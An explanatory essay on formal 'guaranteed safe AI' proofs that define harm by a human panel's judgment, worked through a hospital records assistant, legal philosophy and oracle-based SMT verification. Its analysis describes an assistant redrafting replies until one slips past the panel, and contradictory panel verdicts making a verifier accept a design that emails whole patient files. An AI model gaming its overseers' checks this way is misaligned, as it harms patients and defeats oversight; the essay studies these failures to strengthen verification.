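# Defining harm by the judgment of a human panel inside formal safety guarantees

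## What does it mean to define harm by a panel's judgment?

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that an AI system meets a written specification, or a proven limit on the probability that it fails to. The proof depends on a model of the world in which the system acts. A specification that must rule out harm needs a definition of harm, and nobody has yet written one that is exact enough for a proof and that most people would accept. Some researchers therefore rely on human judgment instead, counting an outcome as harmful if a designated panel of people would judge it harmful.

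Defining harm by a panel's judgment is like agreeing to sell a house at whatever price an independent valuer names. The buyer and seller can both sign the contract before they know the price. A proof, however, needs a mathematical object, and a panel's opinions are not one until somebody turns them into one. This raises doubts about whether the proof still establishes anything and about what an outsider could check. It also raises the question of how fixed the values in the definition are. Deferring to people might keep the meaning of harm open to revision, or it might only delay fixing that meaning until somebody picks the panel.

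### World model, specification, verifier

The best-known statement of the approach is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others. It describes a family of methods that share three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model's predictions to check the system against the specification, and produces a proof that other people can audit.

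The ambition comes from older branches of engineering. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, co-author Nora Ammann recalled that about a quarter of the bridges of the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas a civil engineer today can state the probability of collapse for a given load. Her co-author Ben Goldhaber wanted a similar calibrated probability, such as one in a million, that the plans of an AI system helping to run a power grid would leave the permitted range. Ammann argued that testing alone cannot supply that figure, because testers see only the cases they try, and a powerful system may change the world enough to create new ones.

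A world model can be useful here without being exact. One of the paper's co-authors explains why in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to sceptics. Suppose a model only puts a machine's temperature below 50 degrees. That is imprecise, but if it is true, a proof can rely on it. A model is sound if everything it implies is true, and complete if it implies every truth. Safety requires soundness but often not completeness. The co-author also wants a monitor that compares incoming data with the model's predictions and switches to a cautious backup when they diverge.

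These ideas have since become mainstream in safety research, at least as an aspiration. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes "guaranteed safety by design" among its research areas and gives examples: distilling what a machine has learned into formally verified code, building world models with formal guarantees, and assembling systems from small verified components. None of these examples is about specifying what counts as harm. The list does not claim to be complete, but the omission is typical, and the specification is the part engineers have the fewest tools for.

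### A rule with a gap in it

Consider a hospital that runs an AI assistant to handle requests for patient records. Doctors, relatives, insurers and researchers all write to it. The hospital wants a guarantee that the assistant will not disclose patient data harmfully. As a formula:

$$\Pr_M\big[\,\text{for some } t \le T:\ a_t \in D \ \text{and}\ H(s_t, a_t) = 1\,\big] \ \le\ \varepsilon$$

Here $M$ is the world model, which assigns probabilities to the ways events at the hospital might unfold, and $\Pr_M$ is probability according to that model. The requests are numbered by $t$, and $T$ is the last request that the guarantee covers. The situation in which request $t$ arrives is $s_t$: who is asking, about whom, for what purpose, and what they already know. The assistant's response is $a_t$, and $D$ is the set of responses that disclose patient data. $H$ equals 1 when a response is harmful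 in its situation and 0 when it is not. The hospital chooses $\varepsilon$, the risk it will accept, perhaps one in a million. The guarantee is that the chance of even one harmful disclosure in the period is at most $\varepsilon$. The verifier has to establish this before the assistant starts work. The period ends at $T$ because a guarantee over a short period is easier to obtain. The hospital must then verify the assistant again or shut it down.

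$H$ is the harm predicate. In logic, a predicate is a function that gives a yes or a no for each thing it is applied to, as "is even" does for whole numbers. The hospital still has to define $H$. It could write out a rule that the verifier can read line by line, or it could connect the formula to an oracle, a component that a proof or an algorithm can query but whose inner workings it cannot inspect. A panel that defines harm serves as an oracle in this sense.

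### Why nobody simply writes the definition down

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) and *Counterfactual harm* (2022) both define harm formally and survey rival definitions. The rival definitions conflict on cases that could well arise in a hospital.

Suppose a clerk sends a patient's file to an insurer on Monday. A thief has already copied the hospital's database and would have sold the same file to the same insurer on Tuesday. Give the patient's situation a value of 10 if the file stays private and 4 if the insurer has it. The counterfactual comparative account, which *Counterfactual harm* adopts, compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Both outcomes have a value of 4, ignoring the one-day difference, so the clerk did no harm. On causal accounts, an act is harmful if it causes a state that is bad in itself. The insurer having the file is arguably such a state, so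 the clerk arguably did harm. *Counterfactual harm* objects that "causes" hides the same comparison, since formal methods for attributing causes also rely on what would have happened otherwise. On an event-based account, harm is the loss of some good, so the patient's loss of privacy counts as harm, but the account cannot attribute that loss to the clerk.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* defines harm by adding to a causal model a utility for each outcome and a default utility that serves as a baseline. If the default is 10, the patient has fallen below what he was due and the clerk may have harmed him, but if it is 4, the patient has not fallen below it. The mathematics works with either default, so somebody still has to decide what patients are entitled to expect, which is most of what the hospital wanted the definition to settle.

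Vagueness also makes it hard to write a rule for harm. *Counterfactual harm* cites an account by the philosopher Harman that counts causing mental discomfort as harm. A message that test results have arrived makes almost everyone uncomfortable, and there is no natural threshold at which discomfort starts to matter. Context matters as much. Sending a blood result to the patient's doctor is routine, but if the same result goes to his employer, he may lose his job. A written rule would have to list in advance the relevant differences between recipients, purposes and times.

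The hospital might settle for a proxy, a measurable stand-in for harm, and set $H = 1$ whenever a message contains a name, an address or a record number. A message that gives a birth date, a village and a rare diagnosis passes this test, even though any neighbour can identify the patient from it. A careless clerk might occasionally write such a message, but a system that searches for ways to satisfy as many requests as possible will find many of them, because messages that pass the test and still satisfy a prying requester are the ones whose harm the proxy misses. The safety proof would still be correct, because it covers only harm as the proxy defines it.

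*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests, as a partial remedy, that narrow AI systems could look for gaps in a draft specification by generating surprising implications and counterexamples. This seems useful, but it already relies informally on a human judge of harm, because somebody has to look at the message about the village and recognise it as a harm that the draft missed.

The hospital might be able to avoid defining harm altogether. According to the same reply, guaranteed-safe methods often only need to mark which states a system must not enter in one specific setting, and need no general theory of human preferences. The reply also describes the black-box simplex architecture, in which the verifier checks only that a simpler backup controller could still bring the system back to safety, not that the advanced controller is always safe.

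For a dam or a power grid this is persuasive, since the forbidden region is a range of water levels or voltages. It helps the medical assistant much less. There the forbidden region just is the set of harmful disclosures, so marking it out is the original problem again. Nor can any backup controller retrieve a diagnosis once an employer has read it. The hospital could forbid every disclosure, which makes the guarantee trivially easy to prove and leaves an emergency doctor without the patient's allergies. (The formula would not register that as a failure, because it covers only what the assistant discloses and not what it withholds.)

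The framework's advocates concede much of this. In the interview, Ammann said that the approach does not lend itself to a verifiably safe natural-language chatbot. Goldhaber agreed, but added "not yet". He was unsure whether world models or specifications would turn out to be the tighter constraint, and called formally representing harm to a human a tricky question about values. One commenter on the reply to critics, who had been offered co-authorship of the paper, was harsher, calling it "risible" to claim that anyone will specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. He complained that advocates describe closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the method is feasible, but near-future AI in general when they argue that it matters. The medical assistant falls between these two cases, because its actions are few and easy to log but their harmfulness depends on most of ordinary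 social life.

### Putting people in the place of the definition

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way around the missing definition. A specification, they write, could define harm by how "a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome". The hospital can take this up by appointing a panel of twelve and adopting a new rule: the assistant may disclose patient data only if the panel would not call the disclosure harmful. The predicate $H$ then becomes $H_P$, with $P$ for the panel:

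$$H_P(s,a) = 1 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad v_1(s,a) + v_2(s,a) + \dots + v_{12}(s,a) \ \ge\ 7$$

Each $v_i(s,a)$ is panel member $i$'s vote on response $a$ in situation $s$, with 1 for harmful and 0 for not harmful. The disclosure counts as harmful if at least seven of the twelve members vote that it is. $H_P$ replaces $H$ in the hospital's guarantee, and the rest stays the same. The threshold is a separate choice that can change the outcome. A six-to-six split allows the disclosure when the threshold is seven, but would block it if the threshold were six.

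A panel is appealing because the hospital no longer has to choose between theories of harm to deal with the clerk and the thief. The twelve members don't have to agree on a theory either, as long as they can vote. A panel is also one way to produce the kind of specifications Goldhaber hoped for in the interview, which draw on many people's points of view. He preferred that to trusting any single decision-maker, however virtuous.

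Defining harm by a panel's judgment gives up some of the benefits of formality. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the fully explicit specification as a strength of the framework, because different people can audit it. With a panel, an auditor can read the twelve names and the voting rule, but can't read the content of $H_P$, the list of which disclosures are harmful, because it isn't written down.

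The 2024 paper also ranks kinds of specification from Level 0 to Level 7. It puts human judges at Level 1 and machine-learned predicates at Level 4. This low ranking for human judges is compatible with the paper's willingness to consider a definition of harm by wise humans, because judging cases is different from specifying harm. Judges who look at outcomes one at a time give verdicts only on the outcomes they have seen, while a specification has to give an answer for every situation the world model allows, including the many that no one will ever judge. Case-by-case judgment alone is therefore closer to testing than to proof, and the framework grew out of dissatisfaction with testing.

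A learned predicate gives an answer for every case, but not necessarily a trustworthy one. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, described trying to argue Claude 3, Anthropic's language model, into writing a script for a cyberattack that would supposedly prevent an atrocity. The model conceded that it could not fully justify its refusal, but still refused. Labenz wondered whether such a black box might be more ethical in practice than any rule we could encode. Ammann replied that good character was the wrong sort of property for a system that controls a nuclear plant, because nobody could say how it would behave in unfamiliar conditions. Her point applies equally to a model that judges harm on a panel's behalf.

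### Three readings of "would judge"

The hospital's rule turns on what the panel *would* call harmful, and that word leaves open what the votes $v_i$ are.

The panel's judgments may be votes that people cast. Twelve members meet, read the request and raise their hands. Under this reading, $H_P$ has a known value only for requests the panel has voted on, and the assistant has to wait for a vote on any other request.

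The votes may instead be predicted. The hospital trains a surrogate model on the panel's past decisions and uses its output, $\hat{H}$, in place of the panel's votes. This gives the verifier a definite function that it can evaluate at any time, but a proof about $\hat{H}$ applies only to the surrogate, not to the panel.

The verdict may instead be hypothetical, meaning what the twelve would conclude if they knew all the relevant facts and had as long as they liked to reflect, written $H^*$. The phrase "wise humans would hypothetically judge" leans toward this reading. Philosophers call the broader strategy of specifying values through such a procedure "indirect normativity".

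The readings can lead to different verdicts on the same telephone call. A woman rings at night, says that she is a patient's sister, and asks which ward he is on. The surrogate has learned from many similar requests that the panel allows close relatives to be told, so it returns $\hat{H} = 0$, not harmful. The real panel is asleep, but given the same few facts it might well have voted the same way. However, the caller is actually the patient's former partner, and a court has ordered her to stay away from him. The panel's twelve members would call the disclosure harmful if they knew that, so $H^* = 1$. If the assistant names the ward that night, it complies with the hospital's rule only if the surrogate's prediction counts as the panel's judgment. If the rule requires votes that people have cast, the assistant should have waited, because nobody has voted. If the rule refers to what the twelve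 would conclude with all the facts, the assistant has made a harmful disclosure.

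## Does the panel decide what harm is, or only report it?

Suppose the hospital asks its panel to judge the night call. The twelve members learn about the former partner and the court order but still vote seven to five that naming the ward was harmless. A nurse on the ward thinks they were wrong.

If the panel decides what harm is, then harm is whatever the panel says it is, and the nurse cannot be right to disagree. If the panel only reports harm, its verdict is fallible evidence of a separate fact, and she may well be right. The valuer's figure in a house sale can play both roles. Because the buyer and seller agreed to whatever he named, his figure cannot be the wrong price, but it can still be a poor estimate of what the house is worth.

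### A final verdict can still be wrong

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart uses games to examine the same ambiguity in the slogan that the law is what the courts say it is. Players without a scorer apply the scoring rule themselves and mostly agree. If they then appoint a scorer and make his rulings final, the score is, for the purposes of the game, what he says it is. The scoring rule has not changed, though, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. If he is drunk and records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts even though the ruling is mistaken. A right of appeal doesn't remove the problem, because whoever hears the last appeal is fallible too.

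Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. In that game, no score can be correct or incorrect.

The hospital's rule becomes scorer's discretion if the panel decides what harm is, and stays closer to cricket if the panel only reports it. The assistant needs an answer, and people could argue about harm forever. That is one motive for saying the panel decides, but making its verdicts final is enough to meet the need. The hospital can order the assistant to follow every verdict, with no appeal, and still believe that some are mistaken. A proof needs a definite verdict on each disclosure, and a final verdict is definite whether or not it is correct.

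Hart also considers players who call out a score themselves. In cricket they are applying the scoring rule unofficially, but in scorer's discretion they could only be predicting the scorer. Similarly, on the deciding reading the nurse's complaint could only be a failed forecast of the vote. On the reporting reading she is applying the standard the panel was supposed to apply, and the hospital should treat her complaint as evidence that the panel made a mistake. A surrogate that predicted the panel perfectly would make no errors about harm on the deciding reading, but on the reporting reading it would reproduce all the panel's mistakes.

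Hart thought that a standard leaves some cases unsettled. A rule against vehicles in the park clearly covers cars, but it does not clearly cover a child's electric toy car, because the people who made the rule never weighed peace and quiet against that child's pleasure. Whoever rules on the toy car has to make a choice, though it need not be arbitrary. Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart’s Lost Essay* describes a 1956 essay in which Hart placed discretion between arbitrary choice and applying a determinate rule.

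Harm seems to have the same structure. Telling a stalker where the victim sleeps is plainly harmful, while letting a historian link old records to living families may be an open case. A panel would then be reporting harm in the plain cases and deciding it in some of the open ones, where no answer existed before the vote. This mixed view seems to me the most plausible account of harm, but it doesn't fix the problem for a proof that relies on the panel's verdicts, because the panel can still be wrong in the plain cases, which patients most want the guarantee to cover.

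Hart adds that occasional bad rulings don't change which game is being played, but if the scorer ignores the rule often enough and the players accept it, they are no longer playing cricket. Likewise, a panel that regularly let obvious harms pass would turn the hospital's rule into scorer's discretion, even though no one had changed the wording of the rule or the proof.

### Which way the explanation runs

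Plato's *Euthyphro* contains an older version of the dispute. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others. Euthyphro thinks that acts are pious because the gods love them, and Socrates thinks that the gods love them because they are pious. The philosopher Crispin Wright calls this the Euthyphro contrast. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* sets out his general form of the claim on which both sides agree, and for the hospital it becomes:

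$$x \text{ is harmful} \ \leftrightarrow\ \text{the panel judges, under conditions } C, \text{ that } x \text{ is harmful}$$

The double arrow means that the two sides are either both true or both false. This could be because the panel's judgments determine which disclosures are harmful, or because the panel is very good at recognizing harmful disclosures. The hospital therefore could not tell from even a perfect record of agreement which reading is correct.

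Mark Johnston coined the term "response-dependent" for concepts tied in this way to people's responses. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) describes the general scheme, in which an attribute such as redness or wrongness is the disposition to produce a specified response in specified beings under specified conditions. At the hospital, the beings are the twelve panel members, and the conditions might be that they know the facts, are paying attention and have taken no bribes. Someone who thinks the panel decides what harm is can therefore say that the panel cannot err while these conditions hold, and that votes cast when they do not hold don't count.

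Wright proposed four tests for whether judgments determine a quality. Redness passes all four. Anyone who understands "red" can work out, without experiments, that what normal observers judge red in good light is red. The conditions for judging are specific, such as daylight and normal eyesight, rather than "whatever it takes to get the colour right". They can be stated without assuming what colour the object is. And nothing explains the agreement between judgment and colour better than that the judgments determine the colour. Shape fails because measuring an object can show that a visual judgment of its shape was wrong, and only experience shows that the two usually agree.

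When Wright tried a moral example, the judgment that a remark was culpably insensitive, he found that the conditions had to include a morally suitable judge. But nobody can identify such a judge without already knowing a good deal about which remarks are insensitive. Requiring the judge to hold the right moral principles also comes close to requiring the right answer. The "wise humans" of Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same difficulty. If wisdom includes being right about harm, defining harm by their judgment is circular.

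The hospital could avoid this by choosing the twelve by lot from its patients, with no moral qualification. The conditions would then be independent of harm, but the panel would fail a different test, because somebody who fully understands the word "harmful" can still wonder whether twelve patients drawn by lot will judge correctly. Simon Blackburn made a similar point about moral qualities. He argued that if everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, people would have got worse, and maltreating animals would not have become permissible.

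A defender can reply that only the judgments of people as they actually are now count, so later corruption of the panel would not change what counts as harm. Wright and others similarly say that grass would still be green if everyone went colour-blind tomorrow. The reply protects the definition if the panel deteriorates later, but not if it is already careless today, and it ties harm to the present members' outlook.

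The deciding reading therefore fits the ordinary concept of harm badly. Wright's tests do not establish the reporting reading either, since he concluded that moral values resemble neither colour nor shape. But the reporting reading requires only some standard that a panel can fail to meet. The hospital can still stipulate that "harmful", in its guarantee, means "so judged by the panel", which is a coherent definition that the proof can use. This becomes a problem if the hospital tells patients that the chance of harm is one in a million, because they will take the word in its ordinary sense.

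Panels also raise a version of what Wright's commentators call the chameleon problem. A red chameleon sits on a green carpet in a dark room. When an observer switches on the light to judge its colour, it turns green, so creating good conditions for judging has changed the fact being judged. At the hospital, the twelve panel members must read a diagnosis to decide whether disclosing it would be harmful, and by then twelve more people know it. Wright responds by applying the equivalence only where the conditions actually hold. For the hospital, this would restrict the definition to disclosures that the panel has properly examined, which leaves out most situations in the world model.

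### An ideal judge makes the real one a reporter

Roderick Firth gave the best-known defence of a theory in which the judge is ideal. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) explains that, on such theories, an act is right exactly when an ideal observer would approve of it, and that this approval makes the act right rather than detecting an earlier fact. A summary of Firth's view hosted by the Swiss university EPFL lists the observer's traits, including consistency, disinterest and knowledge of every non-moral fact. Firth left moral facts out of that knowledge to avoid the circularity that arises with the "wise humans".

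On this theory harm still depends on judgment, but the judgment is the ideal observer's, and the hospital's twelve panel members can only estimate it. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* argues that people can make such estimates well. We can predict how a bat will react without having echolocation ourselves, and our estimates of the ideal observer need to be reliable rather than certain. This is a reasonable defence of moral knowledge in general, but a proof needs a number for how reliable the estimates are, and the bat comparison does not supply one.

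### What the same theorem asserts

Suppose the verifier has proved the hospital's guarantee with $H_P$ as the harm predicate. The proof's symbols and steps are the same whether the panel decides what harm is or only reports it.

If the panel decides what harm is, the theorem gives an upper limit on the chance of a harmful disclosure, given the world model, and the panel adds no error of its own, however it behaves. Suppose an insurer bribes seven members to vote that selling it patients' files is harmless. The sale is then harmless by definition, so the theorem remains true but doesn't protect anyone from the insurer. The hospital can write conditions into the definition to exclude bribed votes, but the theorem then assumes that those conditions hold, and somebody has to establish that separately from the proof.

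If the panel reports harm rather than deciding what it is, the theorem limits only the chance of a disclosure that the panel *would call* harmful. To conclude anything about harm itself, the hospital needs a further premise about how many harms the panel misses.

Take a single request. Let $V$ be the event that the assistant makes a disclosure the panel would call harmful, and $R$ the event that it makes one that really is harmful. The verifier has proved that $\Pr(V) \le d$. Let $m$ be the share of real harms that the panel misses, which is the probability that $V$ does not occur given that $R$ does. The panel catches the remaining share, $1-m$. The harms it catches are among the disclosures it calls harmful, so:

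$$\Pr(V)\ \ge\ \Pr(V \text{ and } R)\ =\ (1-m)\,\Pr(R)$$

Dividing by $1-m$, which is possible as long as the panel catches some harms, gives:

$$\Pr(R)\ \le\ \frac{\Pr(V)}{1-m}\ \le\ \frac{d}{1-m}$$

With $d = 0.001$ and a panel that misses a fifth of real harms, the limit is $0.001/0.8 = 0.00125$. In a million requests the hospital should expect at most 1,250 harmful disclosures, of which the panel would recognise 1,000. If the panel misses 99 per cent, the verifier does the same work, but the limit rises to $0.001/0.01 = 0.1$, or 100,000 harmful disclosures in a million requests.

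False alarms do not weaken this limit. A panel that calls innocent disclosures harmful uses up part of $d$ on them and leaves less room for real harms. The drawback is that the doctor cannot get the allergies. The same derivation works for a whole period if $V$ and $R$ stand for at least one such disclosure before request $T$. The share $m$ then refers to periods that contain a real harm but nothing the panel would flag.

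### Why search makes the panel miss more

In the formula, $m$ is the panel's miss rate on the harms that *this assistant* would cause. The miss rate measured on old messages written by clerks may differ, because the assistant chooses its replies partly by whether the panel would pass them.

Imagine that one request in ten comes from somebody who is prying, and that any reply which satisfies such a person does harm. The panel misses a fifth of these replies. A simple assistant drafts one reply and refuses the request if the panel would flag the draft. It causes harm in 2 per cent of all requests. A more persistent assistant writes another draft whenever the panel would flag the last one, up to twenty drafts. If each draft has an independent one-in-five chance of getting past the panel, the chance that at least one does is:

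$$1 - 0.8^{20} \approx 0.988$$

This assistant causes harm in almost 10 per cent of requests, although the panel has become no worse at judging any single draft.

The panel missed every harm that either assistant causes, so $m$ equals 1 for both and the formula gives no limit. If the persistent assistant also lets a flagged harmful reply through in one request in a thousand, $m$ is about 0.99. The limit of 0.1 is then close to the true rate, so the figure of 99 per cent is less extreme than it looks.

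Real drafts are not independent. A panel that catches one version of a message may recognise the next nineteen, which would slow the assistant down, but an assistant that learns what the panel overlooks may need two drafts instead of twenty. An error rate measured on ordinary cases does not apply to an assistant that searches through drafts, so a guarantee requires a limit on $m$ that holds for whatever the assistant would choose. Restricting the assistant to a few dozen standard replies would make such a limit easier to defend, because it would have little to search through.

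### Is a complete definition of harm impossible?

Robin Young's 2025 paper on harm specification, revised in January 2026, argues that a complete specification of harm is impossible whenever harm lies outside the specification. The argument uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Let $O$ be the truth about whether a disclosure is harmful, and $S$ what the specification implies about it. The uncertainty that remains once the specification is known is:

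$$\text{Entropy}(O \mid S)\ =\ \text{Entropy}(O)\ -\ \text{Information}(O;S)$$

Young claims that when harm is external, this remainder is always greater than zero. The formula alone does not show that, because the remainder is zero whenever $S$ settles every case, and a specification could in principle match an external fact exactly. The argument therefore depends on a further premise about harm, that it varies in ways no specification captures. The message that identified a patient by his village and his rare diagnosis makes this premise believable for a hospital.

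If Young is right, a panel that reports harm will either miss some harms or raise some false alarms, but a guarantee can survive both. The limit $d/(1-m)$ only requires $m$ to stay below some known value, and with $m = 0.2$ an incomplete specification raises the hospital's limit from 0.001 to just 0.00125. So if the panel only reports harm, Young's argument rules out a perfect definition but not a useful bound. Under search, the size of the gap between the panel's reports and actual harm is a much more serious problem than the fact that the gap exists.

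Young's argument does not apply if the panel decides what harm is, because harm then no longer lies outside the specification. Once the panel has voted, its verdict makes the disclosure harmful or not. Whether any uncertainty remains before the vote depends on what counts as the specification. The hospital's written text contains twelve names and a voting rule, and its instruction for every disclosure is to ask the panel. If the verifier assigns equal probability to the two verdicts, it has one bit of uncertainty both before and after reading the text, and only the vote removes it. Harm can therefore still be defined as what the panel decides, but this doesn't help a verifier that has to finish its proof before the vote.

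Economists are used to agreements of this kind. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a badly specified reward function, the score an AI system is trained to maximise, to a contract with gaps. A complete contract would specify what to do in every possible situation. Real contracts rely on outside structure to fill their gaps, as the house sale relies on the valuer.

Hart's objection to complete rules goes further than Young's. Young assumes that each case has a true answer, which the specification may fail to capture. Hart thought that lawmakers lack both knowledge of future facts and a settled aim for cases they have not imagined, so an open case may have no true answer until somebody chooses one. He warned that fixing a rule's meaning in advance settles such cases "in the dark". *The Specification Trap* (2025) similarly attributes the weaknesses of alignment methods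 to the closure of a specification, not to specification as such.

None of this means the panel is free to vote as it likes. Holton's *The Exception Proves the Rule* develops a logic in which a rule can bind people even though nobody can list all its exceptions. A standard of harm could bind the twelve members in the same way, and they could violate it in a plain case even if no one could write it out in full.

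Some obstacles remain whichever reading the hospital adopts. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2021 result that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no general procedure can decide at run time whether an action will cause harm. The difficulty is foreseeing consequences, which appointing a panel does not make easier. Consequences that the panel fails to foresee raise $m$ on the reporting reading but do not count as errors on the deciding reading. On the deciding reading, naming the ward was harmless even if the former partner attacks the patient the next evening, because the panel voted that it was.

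## Does a proof stay sound if the panel contradicts itself?

So far the panel has voted once on each disclosure. Suppose it votes twice on the same disclosure, calling it harmful on Monday and harmless on Friday. People often change their minds like this, but if a proof takes both verdicts as premises, its premises contradict each other. In ordinary logic, any claim follows from a contradiction, including the claim that the assistant is safe.

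### How a solver consults a panel

In *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles*, Polgreen, Reynolds and Seshia (2021) work out how a proof can consult an oracle. They start from satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which are programs that look for values that make a logical formula true. The "theories" are background mathematics, such as arithmetic. A formula is satisfiable if there are values that make it true, and unsatisfiable otherwise.

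One of their examples is to find three prime numbers whose product is 76. The established solver CVC4 failed to find an answer when the definition of "prime" was written into the formula. Their prototype, Delphi, found one in under a second by calling a separate program that takes a number and returns yes if it is prime and no if it isn't.

The hospital's panel could take the place of the prime-testing program. To verify a design for the assistant, the solver looks for a counterexample, a case in which the design breaks the rule. Let a case $x$ be a situation together with a disclosure the assistant could make in it. Write $g(x)=1$ if design $g$ makes the disclosure, and $\theta(x)=1$ if the panel calls it harmful. Here $\theta$ is an oracle symbol, a name in the formula for something only the oracle can evaluate. A counterexample is a case that satisfies:

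$$\rho:\quad g(x)=1 \ \text{ and } \ \theta(x)=1$$

This version leaves out the probabilities in the hospital's guarantee and simply forbids harmful disclosures.

At first the solver has no information about $\theta$. Each vote generates an assumption, such as $\theta(c)=1$ if the panel calls case $c$ harmful. Let $A$ be all the assumptions so far. For an oracle that only gives verdicts, Polgreen and colleagues' definitions come to this:

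$$\text{unsatisfiable:}\quad \text{no } x \text{ and no } \theta \text{ make } A \text{ and } \rho \text{ both true}$$

$$\text{satisfiable:}\quad \text{some } x \text{ makes } \rho \text{ true for every } \theta \text{ that agrees with } A$$

Suppose there are three cases, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the design discloses in $a$ and $b$ but refuses in $c$. Before any votes, neither definition applies, because the panel might pass both disclosures or condemn one. If it passes both, no verdict on $c$ can produce a counterexample, so the problem is unsatisfiable and the hospital has verified the design without asking the panel about $c$. If the panel condemns $b$, $b$ is a counterexample whatever the other verdicts are, so the problem is satisfiable.

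### What the theorems assume

Polgreen and colleagues' Algorithm 1 automates this exchange. It starts with an empty list of assumptions. The solver searches for values that satisfy both the formula and the list, inventing any verdicts the list lacks. If it finds none, the algorithm returns "unsatisfiable". If it finds a candidate, a checker replaces each invented verdict with a real one, calling the oracle only if the verdict is not in the list and adding the new answer to the list. If the formula is still true, the algorithm returns "satisfiable" with the counterexample. Otherwise the solver tries again with the longer list.

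In the example, the solver might first propose $a$ with an invented verdict of "harmful". The panel votes that $a$ is harmless, so the candidate fails and the solver moves on to $b$.

Their Theorem III.1 shows that the algorithm returns "unsatisfiable" exactly when the problem is unsatisfiable under the definition, and likewise for "satisfiable". Theorem III.2 shows that the algorithm always finishes if the oracle has finitely many possible questions and the background theory is decidable, meaning that some procedure can settle every formula in it. The algorithm never repeats a question, so at worst it ends up with a complete table of verdicts and an ordinary formula. But a finite number of questions can still be too many for a panel to answer, as with all possible emails of up to a thousand characters.

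Both theorems require a functional oracle, one that always gives the same answer to the same question. The proof of Theorem III.1 relies on this when it assumes that some $\theta$ agrees with every answer in the list. Such a $\theta$ exists exactly when no question in the list has two different answers.

The oracles in the paper's experiments were computer programs, which meet this condition easily. Using an oracle that checked whether a controller was stable, Delphi solved 104 of 112 design problems, while CVC4 solved 16 without one. Other solvers, including cvc5, have since adopted the idea, though Docs.rs' *declare_oracle_fun* still marks cvc5's oracle functions as experimental.

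A panel can be a functional oracle without having good judgment. It could decide each case by tossing a coin, as long as it never changed an answer afterward. A thoughtful panel that corrected even one mistake would not be functional.

### Harmful on Monday, harmless on Friday

Once the list contains both $\theta(c)=1$ and $\theta(c)=0$, no $\theta$ agrees with it. The problem is then unsatisfiable, because no counterexample can agree with the list either. It is also satisfiable, because a claim about every $\theta$ that agrees with the list is trivially true when no such $\theta$ exists. Polgreen and colleagues point out that a problem can be both if the oracles are unrestricted. For the hospital, the same design then both has a counterexample and has none.

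The order of the tests determines which of the two results the hospital gets. Algorithm 1 tests for "unsatisfiable" first, so it reports that there is no counterexample.

Contradictory verdicts are most dangerous in synthesis, where the computer also searches for the design. In Polgreen and colleagues' Algorithm 2, a synthesiser proposes a design and Algorithm 1 looks for a counterexample. If it finds one, Algorithm 2 stores the verdicts, requires later designs to behave correctly in that case, and tries again. If it finds none, Algorithm 2 returns the design as correct. When the formula contains contradictory verdicts, Algorithm 1 cannot find a counterexample to any design, so Algorithm 2 accepts whichever design comes next.

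The panel can contradict itself between runs of Algorithm 1, but not within a single run, because the checker looks in the list of earlier verdicts before it asks the panel. In the published pseudocode, Algorithm 2 keeps the old verdicts and writes them into each new formula, but Algorithm 1 starts every run with an empty list, so the checker asks the panel about old cases again.

Suppose the first design tells a caller who claims to be a patient's sister which ward he is on. On Monday, the panel calls this case, $c$, harmful. The synthesiser then proposes a second design, which refuses $c$ but emails a patient's whole file to anyone who asks. On Friday, the solver proposes an email to an employer as a counterexample. The formula also contains Monday's verdict on $c$, and the new list is empty, so the checker queries the panel about $c$ again. This time the panel calls it harmless. The formula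 now requires the verdict on $c$ to be both 1 and 0, so it can't be satisfied. Algorithm 1 returns "unsatisfiable", and Algorithm 2 returns the second design as correct.

The panel may never have voted on the emails. The second design also handles $c$ with perfect caution, so anyone who reviewed the disputed case would find nothing wrong with the design.

None of this is an error in the theorems. A functional oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, so asking again only wastes a question. An implementation could also share one list between runs, and it is unclear from the pseudocode whether Delphi does.

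Software engineers call a proof vacuous if it succeeds only because its assumptions contradict each other, and they have tools for finding such proofs. *Vacuity*, a documentation page for Certora's commercial verifier, warns that the verifier by default marks rules with contradictory requirements as verified, although the result is meaningless. An optional setting checks for such rules. The developers of Dafny (2023), a programming language with a built-in verifier, added a warning for any proof that finishes without using the goal it was meant to prove. *Static coverage in deductive software verification* describes the technique behind this warning, which also finds parts of a program that the proof leaves unconstrained.

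The hospital can more simply run the solver on the panel's verdicts alone. If the verdicts can't all be true together, it should reject any proof that relies on them. This check takes little compute, and it seems reckless to connect a panel to a verifier without it. However, it doesn't show which verdict to keep, and it misses disagreements between cases that differ only trivially. If Monday's caller asks about a patient in ward 5 and Friday's asks about one in ward 6, the solver treats these as separate questions and accepts opposite verdicts.

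### Keeping the first answer, or the latest

The simplest repair is to record the panel's first verdict on each case and never ask again. The record has exactly one verdict for each case, so both theorems apply to it, but the panel may later disagree with it. For example, if the panel votes on Monday without seeing a court order against the caller and corrects its verdict on Friday, the assistant still follows Monday's verdict. If the panel only reports harm, every mistake it makes on a first vote stays in its miss rate $m$. If the panel's judgment defines harm, its first verdict permanently settles whether a case counts as harm, even if the panel later changes its mind.

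The hospital could keep the latest verdict instead. Ferreira, Henry and colleagues (2023), in *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning*, study this option for programs that build a model of an unknown system by testing it. They define a conflict as a new answer that contradicts an old one in a way that no model of the required kind could express. They recommend keeping the latest answer if the system itself has changed, and the most frequent answer if the conflict is noise.

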